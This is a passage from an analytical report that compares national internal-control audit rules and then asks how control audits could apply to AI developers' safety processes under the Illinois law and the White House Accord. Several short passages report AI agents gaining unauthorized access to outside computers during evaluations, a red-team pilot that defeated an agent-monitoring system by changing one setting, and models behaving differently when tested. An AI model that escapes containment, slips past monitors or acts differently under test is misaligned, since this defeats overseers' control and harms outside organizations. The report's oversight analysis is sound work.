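|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Management | A recognized framework, usually COSO | On the controls, unless the company is exempt | Management discloses the weakness; any auditor's opinion is adverse |
| Japan | Management | National standards based on COSO | On management's report | Management discloses the weakness; the auditor's opinion can still be clean |
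| Canada | Chief executive and finance chief | A control framework, usually COSO | None | The company discloses the weakness |
| United Kingdom | Board | None prescribed | None | The board describes the failure and the remedy |
| China | Board | National standards | On the controls | Adverse opinion; the stock exchange can label the shares as risky |
| South Korea | Management | National framework based on COSO | On the controls, above a size threshold | Adverse opinion |
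| India | Directors of listed companies | Guidance from the accounting profession | On the controls, except at smaller private companies | Modified opinion |
| Germany | Management board | None prescribed | None | No statutory duty to publish a verdict |

### Japan

For fiscal years starting on or after 1 April 2008, Japanese listed companies must assess their ICFR and have their auditor report on the assessment. To limit the cost, Japan requires auditors to give an opinion only on management's report. If the pump company's managers correctly report that nobody reconciles the receivables, the auditor gives that report a clean opinion, as a US auditor would have done under AS 2.

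Japan also gave management a simple way to choose which parts of the company to assess. *J-SOX Explained* (2026), an online guide for foreign companies, describes how management ranks business units, typically by sales, and includes them until they cover about two-thirds of consolidated sales. Suppose the pump company's two factories account for $260 million and $190 million of its $500 million in sales. Together they exceed two-thirds, so management could stop there and leave out the Portuguese subsidiary, which has $44 million. But the subsidiary sells through agents who can return unsold pumps, which makes its revenue easier to misstate than the factories'. Managers were supposed to add such risky processes, but those who applied the sales figure mechanically left them out.

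The Business Accounting Council, which advises Japan's financial regulator, proposed revising the country's internal control standards in an exposure draft (2022). A main reason was that, in a number of cases, serious weaknesses had come to light in areas that management had not assessed. Some companies had also withdrawn an earlier conclusion that their controls were effective, without properly explaining why. The council suspected that managers were not giving enough thought to what could make the accounts wrong. It also noted that Japan's standards had not caught up with COSO's revision, including its greater emphasis on fraud risk.

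The Japan Foreign Trade Council (2023), an association of trading companies, disputed the diagnosis. Only 20 to 30 percent of corrected control reports involved weaknesses outside the assessed areas. The association argued that, because those areas cover about two-thirds of a company, weaknesses come to light at about the same rate inside and outside them, and that assessing more of the company would not reduce the number of corrections.

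These figures imply that in 70 to 80 percent of the corrected reports, the weakness was in an area management had assessed, which is more worrying than the association made it sound. The figures are also a poor guide to how much of a company management should assess, because corrected reports leave out the weaknesses that management found in time, and finding those is the main benefit of assessing an area. They also leave out weaknesses that nobody has found yet, which are probably more common in areas nobody has examined.

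The revised standards apply to fiscal years starting on or after 1 April 2024 (Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association, 2023). Management must now choose which areas to assess based on risk and disclose how it chose them (Financial Services Agency, *Access FSA*, 2023). The two-thirds figure remains as an example, but companies should not apply it mechanically. A company that corrects its report must also explain the reasons in more detail. At the pump company, management could still leave out Portugal, but it would have to publish its reasoning, and an investor who knew about the agents could object.

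The revision did not change what the auditor gives an opinion on. In its replies to comments (2023), the Financial Services Agency treated questions that might require new legislation as medium- to long-term issues. One commenter had asked for a timetable and suggested the long wait for a revision might have made the system less effective.

### Canada

In February 2005 the securities regulators of every Canadian province and territory except British Columbia proposed rules substantially the same as Section 404, including an auditor's opinion. In March 2006 all of them agreed to drop that proposal. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Notice 52-313* (2006) cites the delays and debate in the United States over Section 404, and says the replacement plan balances costs against benefits.

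The chief executive and chief financial officer would instead certify that they had evaluated ICFR, and the company would publish their conclusions. The regulators thought this would make managers pay more attention to controls and hold them accountable. Their staff would review the disclosures and might ask for the supporting work, particularly if a company's filings contained material misstatements. The auditor would still have to understand the controls relevant to the audit and read management's discussion of them for inconsistencies.

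The timing probably hurt the case for attestation. Canada made its decision while US auditors were working under AS 2, the most expensive version of the control audit, which the PCAOB replaced a year later. The regulators promised to consider later whether auditor involvement would be worth its cost, but Canada still does not require it.

The 2006 plan covered companies of every size, on the grounds that internal control matters at all of them. The final rule, National Instrument 52-109, took effect in December 2008 and let venture issuers, mostly small companies on junior exchanges, file a certificate that contains no statements about ICFR. So size determined who had to report in Canada too, although companies there did not have to pay for an ICFR audit.

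Canadian companies that also list in the United States remain subject to the US rules. Mondaq's *CSA Rejects SOX 404 for Canada* criticized this as a two-tier market and argued that the regulators had misjudged what investors expected. It also called the decision unwelcome for the independent directors of companies listed only in Canada, who have to oversee the controls without an auditor's opinion on them.

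### The United Kingdom

British listed companies follow a corporate governance code on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a company may depart from a provision if it explains why. From 1999, the Turnbull guidance set out how boards should review their controls every year. A board had to report that it had done the review but did not have to disclose its conclusions. The SEC accepted the guidance as a framework for US filers.

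In 2018 an official review of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, called for serious consideration of a stronger internal control framework, according to EY. The FRC tightened Provision 29 of the UK governance code in the 2024 version, but the revised provision took effect a year after the rest of the code, according to Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026).

For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the board must declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also explain how it monitored and reviewed them, and describe any that were not working and what it is doing about them. "Material controls" include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. A British company's report could therefore include poor factory safety, which cannot make a US pump maker's ICFR ineffective unless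 it affects the accounts.

Under Provision 29 of the UK Code, the board decides which controls are material. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* reports that most companies seem to have identified 30 to 50, but the regulator will not suggest a number, judge the selection or supply wording for the board's declaration. Companies do not have to list the controls or describe their tests. *Revisions to Provision 29 of the UK Code*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, contrasts this approach with the large body of guidance on COSO available to US companies.

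This freedom makes declarations hard to compare. One pump maker might count the safety checks on its presses as a material control and report that they failed, while another with the same failure might not count them as material and declare all its material controls effective. The SEC requires US companies to use a recognized framework largely to prevent this.

As in the United States, a British company can avoid reporting a failure by fixing the control before year-end, although the FRC expects boards to discuss problems that became public during the year. A British board does not have to revise its declaration if the regulator later finds an error that forces the company to restate its accounts, whereas a US company that restates to correct a material error usually has to admit a material weakness.

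The auditor's opinion does not cover the declaration, and she does not have to test the material controls. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026), on auditors' responsibilities, explains that she reads the declaration and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what she learned in her audit. If she found a significant deficiency in controls over receivables and the board declares those controls effective, she has to judge whether the two conflict. The FRC says they do not always conflict. The deficiency may be too small to undermine the declaration, or the company may have fixed it before year-end.

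Investors may learn more from a change to auditing standards. According to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, standards revised in June 2026 require the auditor of a company that applies the code to explain in her report how the company's internal control affected the audit. If she writes that she could not rely on the controls over receivables and tested many more balances directly, an investor has independent evidence about those controls, even without an opinion on them.

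The first declarations will appear in annual reports published in 2027, so the evidence so far concerns preparation. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) found that 25 companies in its sample did not report clearly, or at all, whether they had reviewed the effectiveness of their controls, although they were already expected to under the older code. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that 92 of the 100 companies in the regulator's sample described some preparation for Provision 29 by 2026, and that several had already disclosed weaknesses.

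Companies told the FRC that their financial controls were well developed but that other controls needed more work, according to CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026). This is unsurprising, since auditors have looked mainly at financial controls for decades. Companies also worried that detailed disclosures about cybersecurity could help attackers. In September 2026 the FRC answered that the declaration should focus on how the company gained assurance and what it concluded, not on technical details (Mondaq's *Reporting Under Provision 29 UK Corporate Governance Code* summarizes the guidance).

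A board can also decline to make the declaration and explain why. In the 2026 sample, 39 percent of companies departed from at least one provision of the code, up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update* (2026). Most of the common departures concerned chairs and board evaluations, so they are not a guide to how many companies will depart from Provision 29. But the FRC found that companies could explain their departures better, and a weak explanation for a missing declaration would leave investors with very little information about the company's controls.

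### China, South Korea and India

China's finance ministry and other agencies issued a national standard for internal control in 2008 and guidelines for assessments and audits in 2010. The requirements first applied in 2011, to companies listed both in China and abroad. Between 2012 and 2014 they expanded to companies on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, starting with state-controlled ones. A December 2023 notice extended the audits to companies on the ChiNext board and the Beijing exchange, beginning with their 2024 annual reports.

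Auditors in China give an opinion on ICFR, as auditors in the United States do. If they happen to notice a material weakness in other controls, such as those over factory safety, they must describe it in a separate paragraph of their report. This gives investors some information about operational risks without requiring auditors to audit every control.

South Korea tightened its rules after an accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Auditors had previously only reviewed a company's report on its controls, mostly by asking questions, with much less testing than in an audit. A law that took effect in November 2018 introduced a full audit requirement, starting with fiscal year 2019 for listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won. It covered companies with at least 500 billion won from 2020 and those with at least 100 billion from 2022. The smallest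 listed companies were due to follow in 2023, but the government exempted them and still requires only a review.

India's Companies Act of 2013, passed after a fraud at the software company Satyam, requires auditors to report whether a company has adequate internal financial controls and whether they operate effectively. The requirement took effect for financial years starting on or after 1 April 2015. It applies even to companies with no publicly traded shares, though the government exempted many smaller private ones in 2017.

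Attestation has also spread to newer markets. The Financial Reporting Council of Nigeria (2024) has issued guidance for independent attestation of management's assessment. The guidance includes controls over information systems but, like Section 404, covers only ICFR.

### The European Union and Wirecard

EU law requires a listed company to describe the main features of its internal control and risk management for financial reporting, and requires its audit committee to monitor whether they are effective. It does not require management to state whether internal control is effective, or an auditor to give an opinion on it. The pump company could satisfy the disclosure rule by describing its credit approval and its shipping match without saying whether employees carry them out.

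Germany reconsidered its rules after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard's auditor had approved its accounts for years before Wirecard admitted that month that €1.9 billion in cash on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency within days.

Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021 explicitly requires the management board of a listed company to set up appropriate and effective internal control and risk management systems. It made audit committees mandatory at companies such as listed firms and banks, limited an audit firm's tenure there to ten years, and raised auditors' liability for negligence. It also gave the financial regulator BaFin stronger powers to investigate accounts, replacing a system in which a private panel usually investigated first. Since 2022 the German governance code, which also works by comply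 or explain, has recommended that companies comment on whether their systems are adequate and effective.

The reform did not introduce control audits, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the fraud at Wirecard. An auditor of the controls would have had to ask the right question, which was how the company confirmed cash that outside trustees supposedly held. But people willing to forge bank documents can also forge evidence of a control. Direct, independent confirmation from the banks would have been better evidence, and the ordinary audit of the accounts already called for it.

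### Comparing weakness rates, fees and reporting quality

In the first year of Japan's regime, about 2 percent of companies reported a material weakness, compared with the 16 percent that received adverse opinions in the first year of US control audits. Japanese companies may have had better controls, and they had more time to prepare and could learn from American mistakes. But differences in the rules could have produced much of the gap even if controls were equally good.

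Suppose 160 of 1,000 companies have one material weakness each, spread evenly across their sales. If every company assesses only the operations that produce two-thirds of its sales, about 107 of the weaknesses are in the areas assessed. If managers then classify half of these as less severe, and auditors accept their reasons, about 53 companies report a material weakness. The reported rate falls from 16 percent to about 5 percent with no change in the controls.

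A Chinese company with an adverse opinion on its controls can receive a warning label on its shares, and repeated adverse opinions can lead to delisting. These penalties give managers a strong reason to fix their controls, but also to resist the auditor's classification of deficiencies. A high rate of reported weaknesses where penalties are light may therefore mean that companies are being candid, while a low rate where penalties are heavy may mean either that controls are good or that weaknesses go unreported. Regulators can tell which only by checking some of the clean reports, as the PCAOB's inspectors do.

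Canadian companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls only if they also list in the United States. These companies tend to be larger than those listed only at home, and they also face US regulators and shareholder lawsuits, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of attestation. Attestation may be only part of the reason for their higher audit fees and for any difference in the reliability of their accounts.

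South Korea offers a better comparison. In 2020, companies with slightly more than 500 billion won in assets moved to a full audit of their controls, while those with slightly less kept the review. Both groups had to report on their controls, so, unlike in the studies of US banks, a difference between them would come from the auditor's extra work and not from management's assessment. The comparison is less reliable for fees, because the same reform introduced standard audit hours and let the regulator appoint some companies' auditors. Both changes could raise fees even if auditors examined controls the same way.

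## What current laws and pledges require of audits of AI developers

Most of the control audits described so far cover only financial reporting. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires audits of how AI developers manage severe risks, California and Virginia began work on rules for the auditors, and six technology companies voluntarily promised audits. These measures differ in what the auditor examines, which criteria the auditor uses and who may read the report.

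### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls and audits:

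- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

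A public company has much the same arrangement for its accounts, with management's controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the Accord is voluntary and leaves out most of the rules that support a Section 404 audit. According to the National Law Review, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, doesn't require the results to be published, and names no agency to supervise compliance. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

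The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows very different kinds of work. One company could hire a firm to read its procedures and interview its staff, while another could hire security researchers to attack the environment where it tests its models. Both could say they had kept the pledge, and outsiders might not see either report.

### The Illinois audit

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to a developer that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

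From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

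The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from using models inside the company. The Act does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards.

The developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later. Under the Act's text, the audit covers only compliance with Section 10, though Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires the developer to follow and update the framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about risk. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer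 reports safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

Her report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any "material deviations", with an explanation, the reasons for them and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the requirements;
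- the methods of the audit and the kind of information she reviewed;
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor's signature.

The Act does not define substantial compliance or material deviation, so two auditors with the same evidence could easily reach different conclusions. Under AS 2201, a single material weakness always requires an adverse opinion. The Illinois Act has no equivalent rule, so an auditor could report a material deviation and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied.

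The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but the Act does not specify who should write the equivalent for AI safety. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit clause does not require the auditor to rotate off the client after some years or make independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

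The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect model weights and security plans from theft, but they could leave her with few records to defend her conclusions if someone later challenged them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The two offices get access to the report "with redactions" on request. Another clause protects any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected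 they might sometimes obtain one.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $3 million every 23 minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The publicity may matter more than the fine, as at Magnum Hunter.

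The Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal text must require both incident reports and independent audits, so the Accord, which requires nothing, is unlikely to qualify.

### Following a procedure and having a control that works

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a team will test each model before release to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and that a senior officer will review the result. The Illinois auditor can check the date of the test, the team's report and the officer's approval. If all three are in order, the developer has followed its procedure.

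The test may still be a poor one. If the team asked 50 simple questions and the model refused to answer them, a patient user might get the same information by rephrasing the request. The developer would have complied with its framework by running the test as prescribed, but the test would have missed the danger. An auditor of internal controls would call the test's design ineffective.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. An ambitious auditor might use the required assessment of internal controls to examine whether the test was any good. But the Act specifically requires her to assess only one feature of those controls, the role of senior personnel, so a cautious auditor could concentrate on job descriptions and reporting lines.

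The Accord is closer to a control audit on this point, because its external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". But that wording does not clearly cover whether the controls are well designed. For example, a test of 50 easy questions may operate as intended and still be poorly designed.

### California, Virginia and other rules

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. This summary comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified on the bills. As the group describes them, neither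 law requires developers to buy an audit.

The laws could still affect the Illinois audits. An auditor who examines a San Francisco developer for Illinois would probably be conducting an AI audit in California and would therefore have to register there. California's standards could also supply some of the detail missing from the Illinois Act, if auditors treat them as best practice.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

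California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Neither requires an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

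The European Union's Digital Services Act, which is not specific to AI, requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a particular system against legal requirements. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, according to Cooley.

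### What developers' own frameworks promise

An Illinois auditor will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, so the value of the audit depends heavily on what the developer has promised in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

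Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Most also scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. The scores measure only what companies had written down, so a developer with a capable internal audit team could score zero because its framework did not mention the team. A company could also score well for promises in its framework that it may not keep.

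The frameworks' wording would cause an auditor more trouble than their gaps. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. If a company writes that it may consider a pause when a model passes a threshold, it complies whether it pauses or not. The Illinois Act may encourage such language, because a developer that breaks a precise promise violates the law.

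These scores date from December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Some later promises go further than most of the frameworks. The Accord commits its signatories to having an internal checking team and an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company's stock market prospectus repeats that pledge but makes other steps to slow AI development depend on the whole industry. Unless a company writes these pledges into its framework, an Illinois auditor may have no basis for reporting a breach.

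### Section 404 at a listed AI developer

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls the biggest public stock offering ever. OpenAI appears to still be private but has reportedly hired bankers for an offering (Miami Herald). Elon Musk's xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have been listed for years and already have control audits.

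Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a non-accelerated filer, a category exempt from attestation. The company has this status only because it is new to the market. It is not an emerging growth company, and the shares it sold in the offering alone were worth more than 100 times the $700 million threshold for the largest filers. Under current rules, its auditor would first have to give an opinion on ICFR as of 31 December 2027 and publish it in early 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The SEC's proposed five-year exemption for new companies would postpone that opinion.

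The control audit would cover, for example, how Anthropic measures customers' use of its models and calculates revenue from it. It would also cover the accounting for Anthropic's leases, part of about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to match invoices with contracts, the audit would cover the controls over that use too.

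The audit would generally leave out the controls that keep models from causing harm. If a model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's database, the failed containment would not by itself make Anthropic's accounts wrong, so it would not be a material weakness in ICFR. If the other company sued, Anthropic would have to decide whether to record or disclose a loss, and the controls over that decision are part of ICFR. The possible loss would have to be very large to be material at a company of Anthropic's size.

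Stolen model weights are a harder case. ICFR includes controls over assets whose unauthorized use could materially affect the financial statements, but US accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense, not an asset. The theft of weights worth billions could therefore leave the balance sheet largely unchanged.

The quarterly certifications under Section 302 cover more than ICFR, so executives need a process for learning of safety incidents that investors would consider important, but the outside auditor does not give an opinion on that process.

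The table compares the main instruments with Section 404(b).

| Instrument | What the auditor examines | Criteria | Who may audit | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404(b) | Whether ICFR is effective | A recognized framework, usually COSO | A firm that the PCAOB registers and inspects | Every year, unless exempt | The public |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Whether safety controls operate as intended | None yet; companies will develop standards | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set qualifications | Not specified | The board committee; no duty to publish |
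| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with Section 10, plus an assessment of internal controls | The Act and the developer's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer; no license | Every year from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required | Working groups will establish standards | Only registered auditors | Not applicable | Not applicable |
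| Developers' frameworks (late 2025) | Varies; seven of twelve had no commitment on internal audit | The company's own policy | Varies | Varies | Varies |

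## Which parts of the control audit can be applied to AI safety processes

The Illinois law and the White House Accord both call for an outside auditor, but they leave out most of what supports one in financial reporting. In a November 2026 Korea Times article, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang proposed borrowing more of it through securities rules modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. Independent auditors would regularly assess a developer's critical safety controls, and regulators would scrutinize "material weaknesses" in them. She did not define a material weakness in a safety control, and that definition is probably the hardest part to transfer.

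| Part of the control audit | For AI safety processes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for good controls (COSO) | Carries over | COSO already covers goals other than financial reporting |
| Standards for a correct result (accounting principles) | No counterpart | Nobody has settled what counts as safe enough |
| Top-down scope | Needs changing | No set of accounts lists everything the developer runs |
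| Tests of operation | Carry over | A release either had its approval or did not |
| Tests of design | Need changing | The auditor must know whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model |
| Severity grades | Need a new definition | Nothing yet corresponds to a material misstatement |
| Annual public opinion | Needs changing | Models change within months, and some details are dangerous to publish |
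| Inspection of auditors | No counterpart yet | No established body does it |

### Criteria

An auditor of AI safety processes could use COSO's principles on independent boards, competent staff and reporting deficiencies almost unchanged. But she would have no equivalent of the accounting principles that determine, for example, whether a company may record a sale in December.

AI safety auditors have no agreed standard for what a safe release looks like. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices. They concede that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for such audits. Until such criteria exist, auditors would have to combine laws, technical standards, industry practice and the developer's own commitments.

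The developer's own safety framework is the easiest of these to use. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how a reviewer could make one testable. The reviewer first turns a commitment into an objective, such as keeping the safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The company then lists controls that serve the objective, such as two named employees who monitor the safety case and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer picks controls at random and records whether the company has implemented each one.

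A control audit works only if the safety framework commits the company to something. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 promise by Anthropic that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company could hardly break this promise, because "may" doesn't require it to consult anyone. They recommend if-then commitments that specify what would trigger the consultation.

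Even a precise safety framework is still written by the company itself, and the SEC would not accept a company's own framework as the criteria for evaluating ICFR. A control audit needs some of both reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish: a compliance review of whether the company follows its framework, and an adequacy review of whether the framework and its implementation are good enough.

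### Scope

The top-down method suits AI safety well in principle. The auditor would start with the harms that matter and work down to the controls that should prevent them. Brundage and colleagues suggest four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

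An auditor would find it harder to confirm that a list of AI systems is complete. The pump company's consolidated accounts cover all its factories and offices, so its auditor can begin with a complete list. An AI developer may run public models, unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship model could reach a correct conclusion about it and miss the developer's riskiest system. A model can also become more dangerous without changing if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

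Compute accounting, which tracks what the company's chips were used for, is the closest equivalent to a ledger. If the records don't account for a month of heavy use, someone may have trained a model that the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult, and expect that auditors doing less thorough work will have to rely on the company's own statements about how it used its chips.

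An audit of AI safety processes should also cover outside contractors, just as the payroll firm's controls can form part of the pump company's ICFR. Zhang describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. Investigators traced them to miscommunication between Anthropic and its evaluation partner and to badly configured test environments. An auditor who tested only the models would have had little chance of finding either cause.

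### Three missing evaluations

Suppose a developer's framework requires a team to test, before every release, whether the model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and requires the head of safety to sign the result. The developer made 24 releases this year, and three have no signed evaluation.

To test whether the control operates, the auditor takes her list of releases from the system that deploys them, because she could not find a missing evaluation by looking only at the folder of signed ones. With only 24 releases, she should check them all. If she picked 10 at random, she would have an 18 percent chance of missing all three failures.

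The failure rate is 12.5 percent, above the 5 to 10 percent that large audit firms typically tolerate. The company explains that two of the three releases were speed updates to models it had already evaluated. The third was a new, more capable model that a manager released before the team had finished evaluating it. The evaluation was completed nine days late and placed the model below the company's danger threshold. These circumstances don't change the test result, because the control did not operate as prescribed.

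Some of the design questions are familiar from financial audits. The deployment system apparently does not block an unsigned model, so the control depends on people remembering it. If the head of safety earns a bonus for meeting release dates, she has the same conflict as a salesperson who approves her own customers' credit. The auditor would also compare the version the team tested with the version customers received.

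Auditors are less familiar with judging whether an evaluation would catch a dangerous model. If an auditor repeats the evaluation and gets the same score, she has good evidence that the team reported honestly, but little evidence that the score measures danger. She might also run the evaluation on a model that outside experts have already shown to have the dangerous capability. If that model passes, the evaluation's design is ineffective, and if it fails, she knows that the evaluation catches at least one dangerous model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a reassuring score may not describe how they behave in use.

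Attacking a control can reveal design flaws that no signed record would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made Anthropic misclassify its agents' traffic, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. This kind of testing is routine in security work but rare in audits of financial controls.

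### Grading the failure

The auditor must now decide how serious the three missing evaluations are. As with ICFR, the late evaluation's good result would not make the lapse less serious, because severity depends on what problems could have been missed. But she cannot grade the severity until someone defines what harm is equivalent to a material misstatement.

Suppose the new model had a 10 percent chance of crossing the company's danger threshold and each speed update had a 0.5 percent chance. Suppose also that if a model crosses the threshold and the company releases it without extra safeguards, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident large enough to count as catastrophic under the Illinois law.

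| Harm that corresponds to a material misstatement | Chance across the three releases | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| A release without a signed evaluation | Certain, since it happened | Material weakness after any lapse |
| A release above the danger threshold without the extra safeguards | About 11% | Material weakness |
| A catastrophic incident | About 1 in 9,000 | Less severe, because the chance is remote |

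The same failure can receive opposite grades depending on the definition. Under the first definition, a forgotten signature on a trivial update is as bad as anything the company could do. Under the third, almost no failure would count as a material weakness, because any particular lapse is nearly always unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

The middle definition is the most promising and the closest to accounting. A material misstatement comes before any loss to investors. The auditor has to judge whether the error would matter to investors, but she doesn't have to predict whether they will lose money. Similarly, she could grade a safety control by whether it lets an unsafe release through, without forecasting an attack.

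This leaves the threshold open, and the developer usually sets it. A company that wanted to report fewer material weaknesses could raise it. Brundage and colleagues note that, unlike in finance, people do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's capabilities should require a new assessment.

The percentages are also hard to estimate for AI because catastrophic incidents are too rare to provide enough data. By contrast, an auditor of receivables can look at years of posting errors, and researchers can use hundreds of restatements to check whether material weakness reports were useful warnings. Near misses could provide some of the missing data, as they do in aviation and nuclear power, but only if companies record them and let auditors see the records.

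The "reasonable possibility" threshold is also poorly suited to rare and severe harms. Accountants can ignore a remote chance because the worst result is usually a set of accounts that someone later corrects. A 1 in 9,000 chance of mass casualties may deserve attention even though it is remote by the accounting definition. A safety standard might therefore need a likelihood threshold that falls as the possible harm grows, which the ICFR standard lacks.

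Compensating controls are easier to apply to AI safety processes. A missing evaluation matters much less if the developer puts its strongest safeguards on every release by default and the auditor has tested them. Monitoring after release may also compensate, but only if the developer can still act on what it finds. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

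The indicators of a material weakness would need little change. If the manager released the new model early because the chief executive wanted to beat a competitor, the auditor would learn something about the whole company, regardless of what the evaluation later found. A yes-or-no scheme like the one Homewood and colleagues describe would record an executive's override and a forgotten signature the same way.

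### Timing and publication

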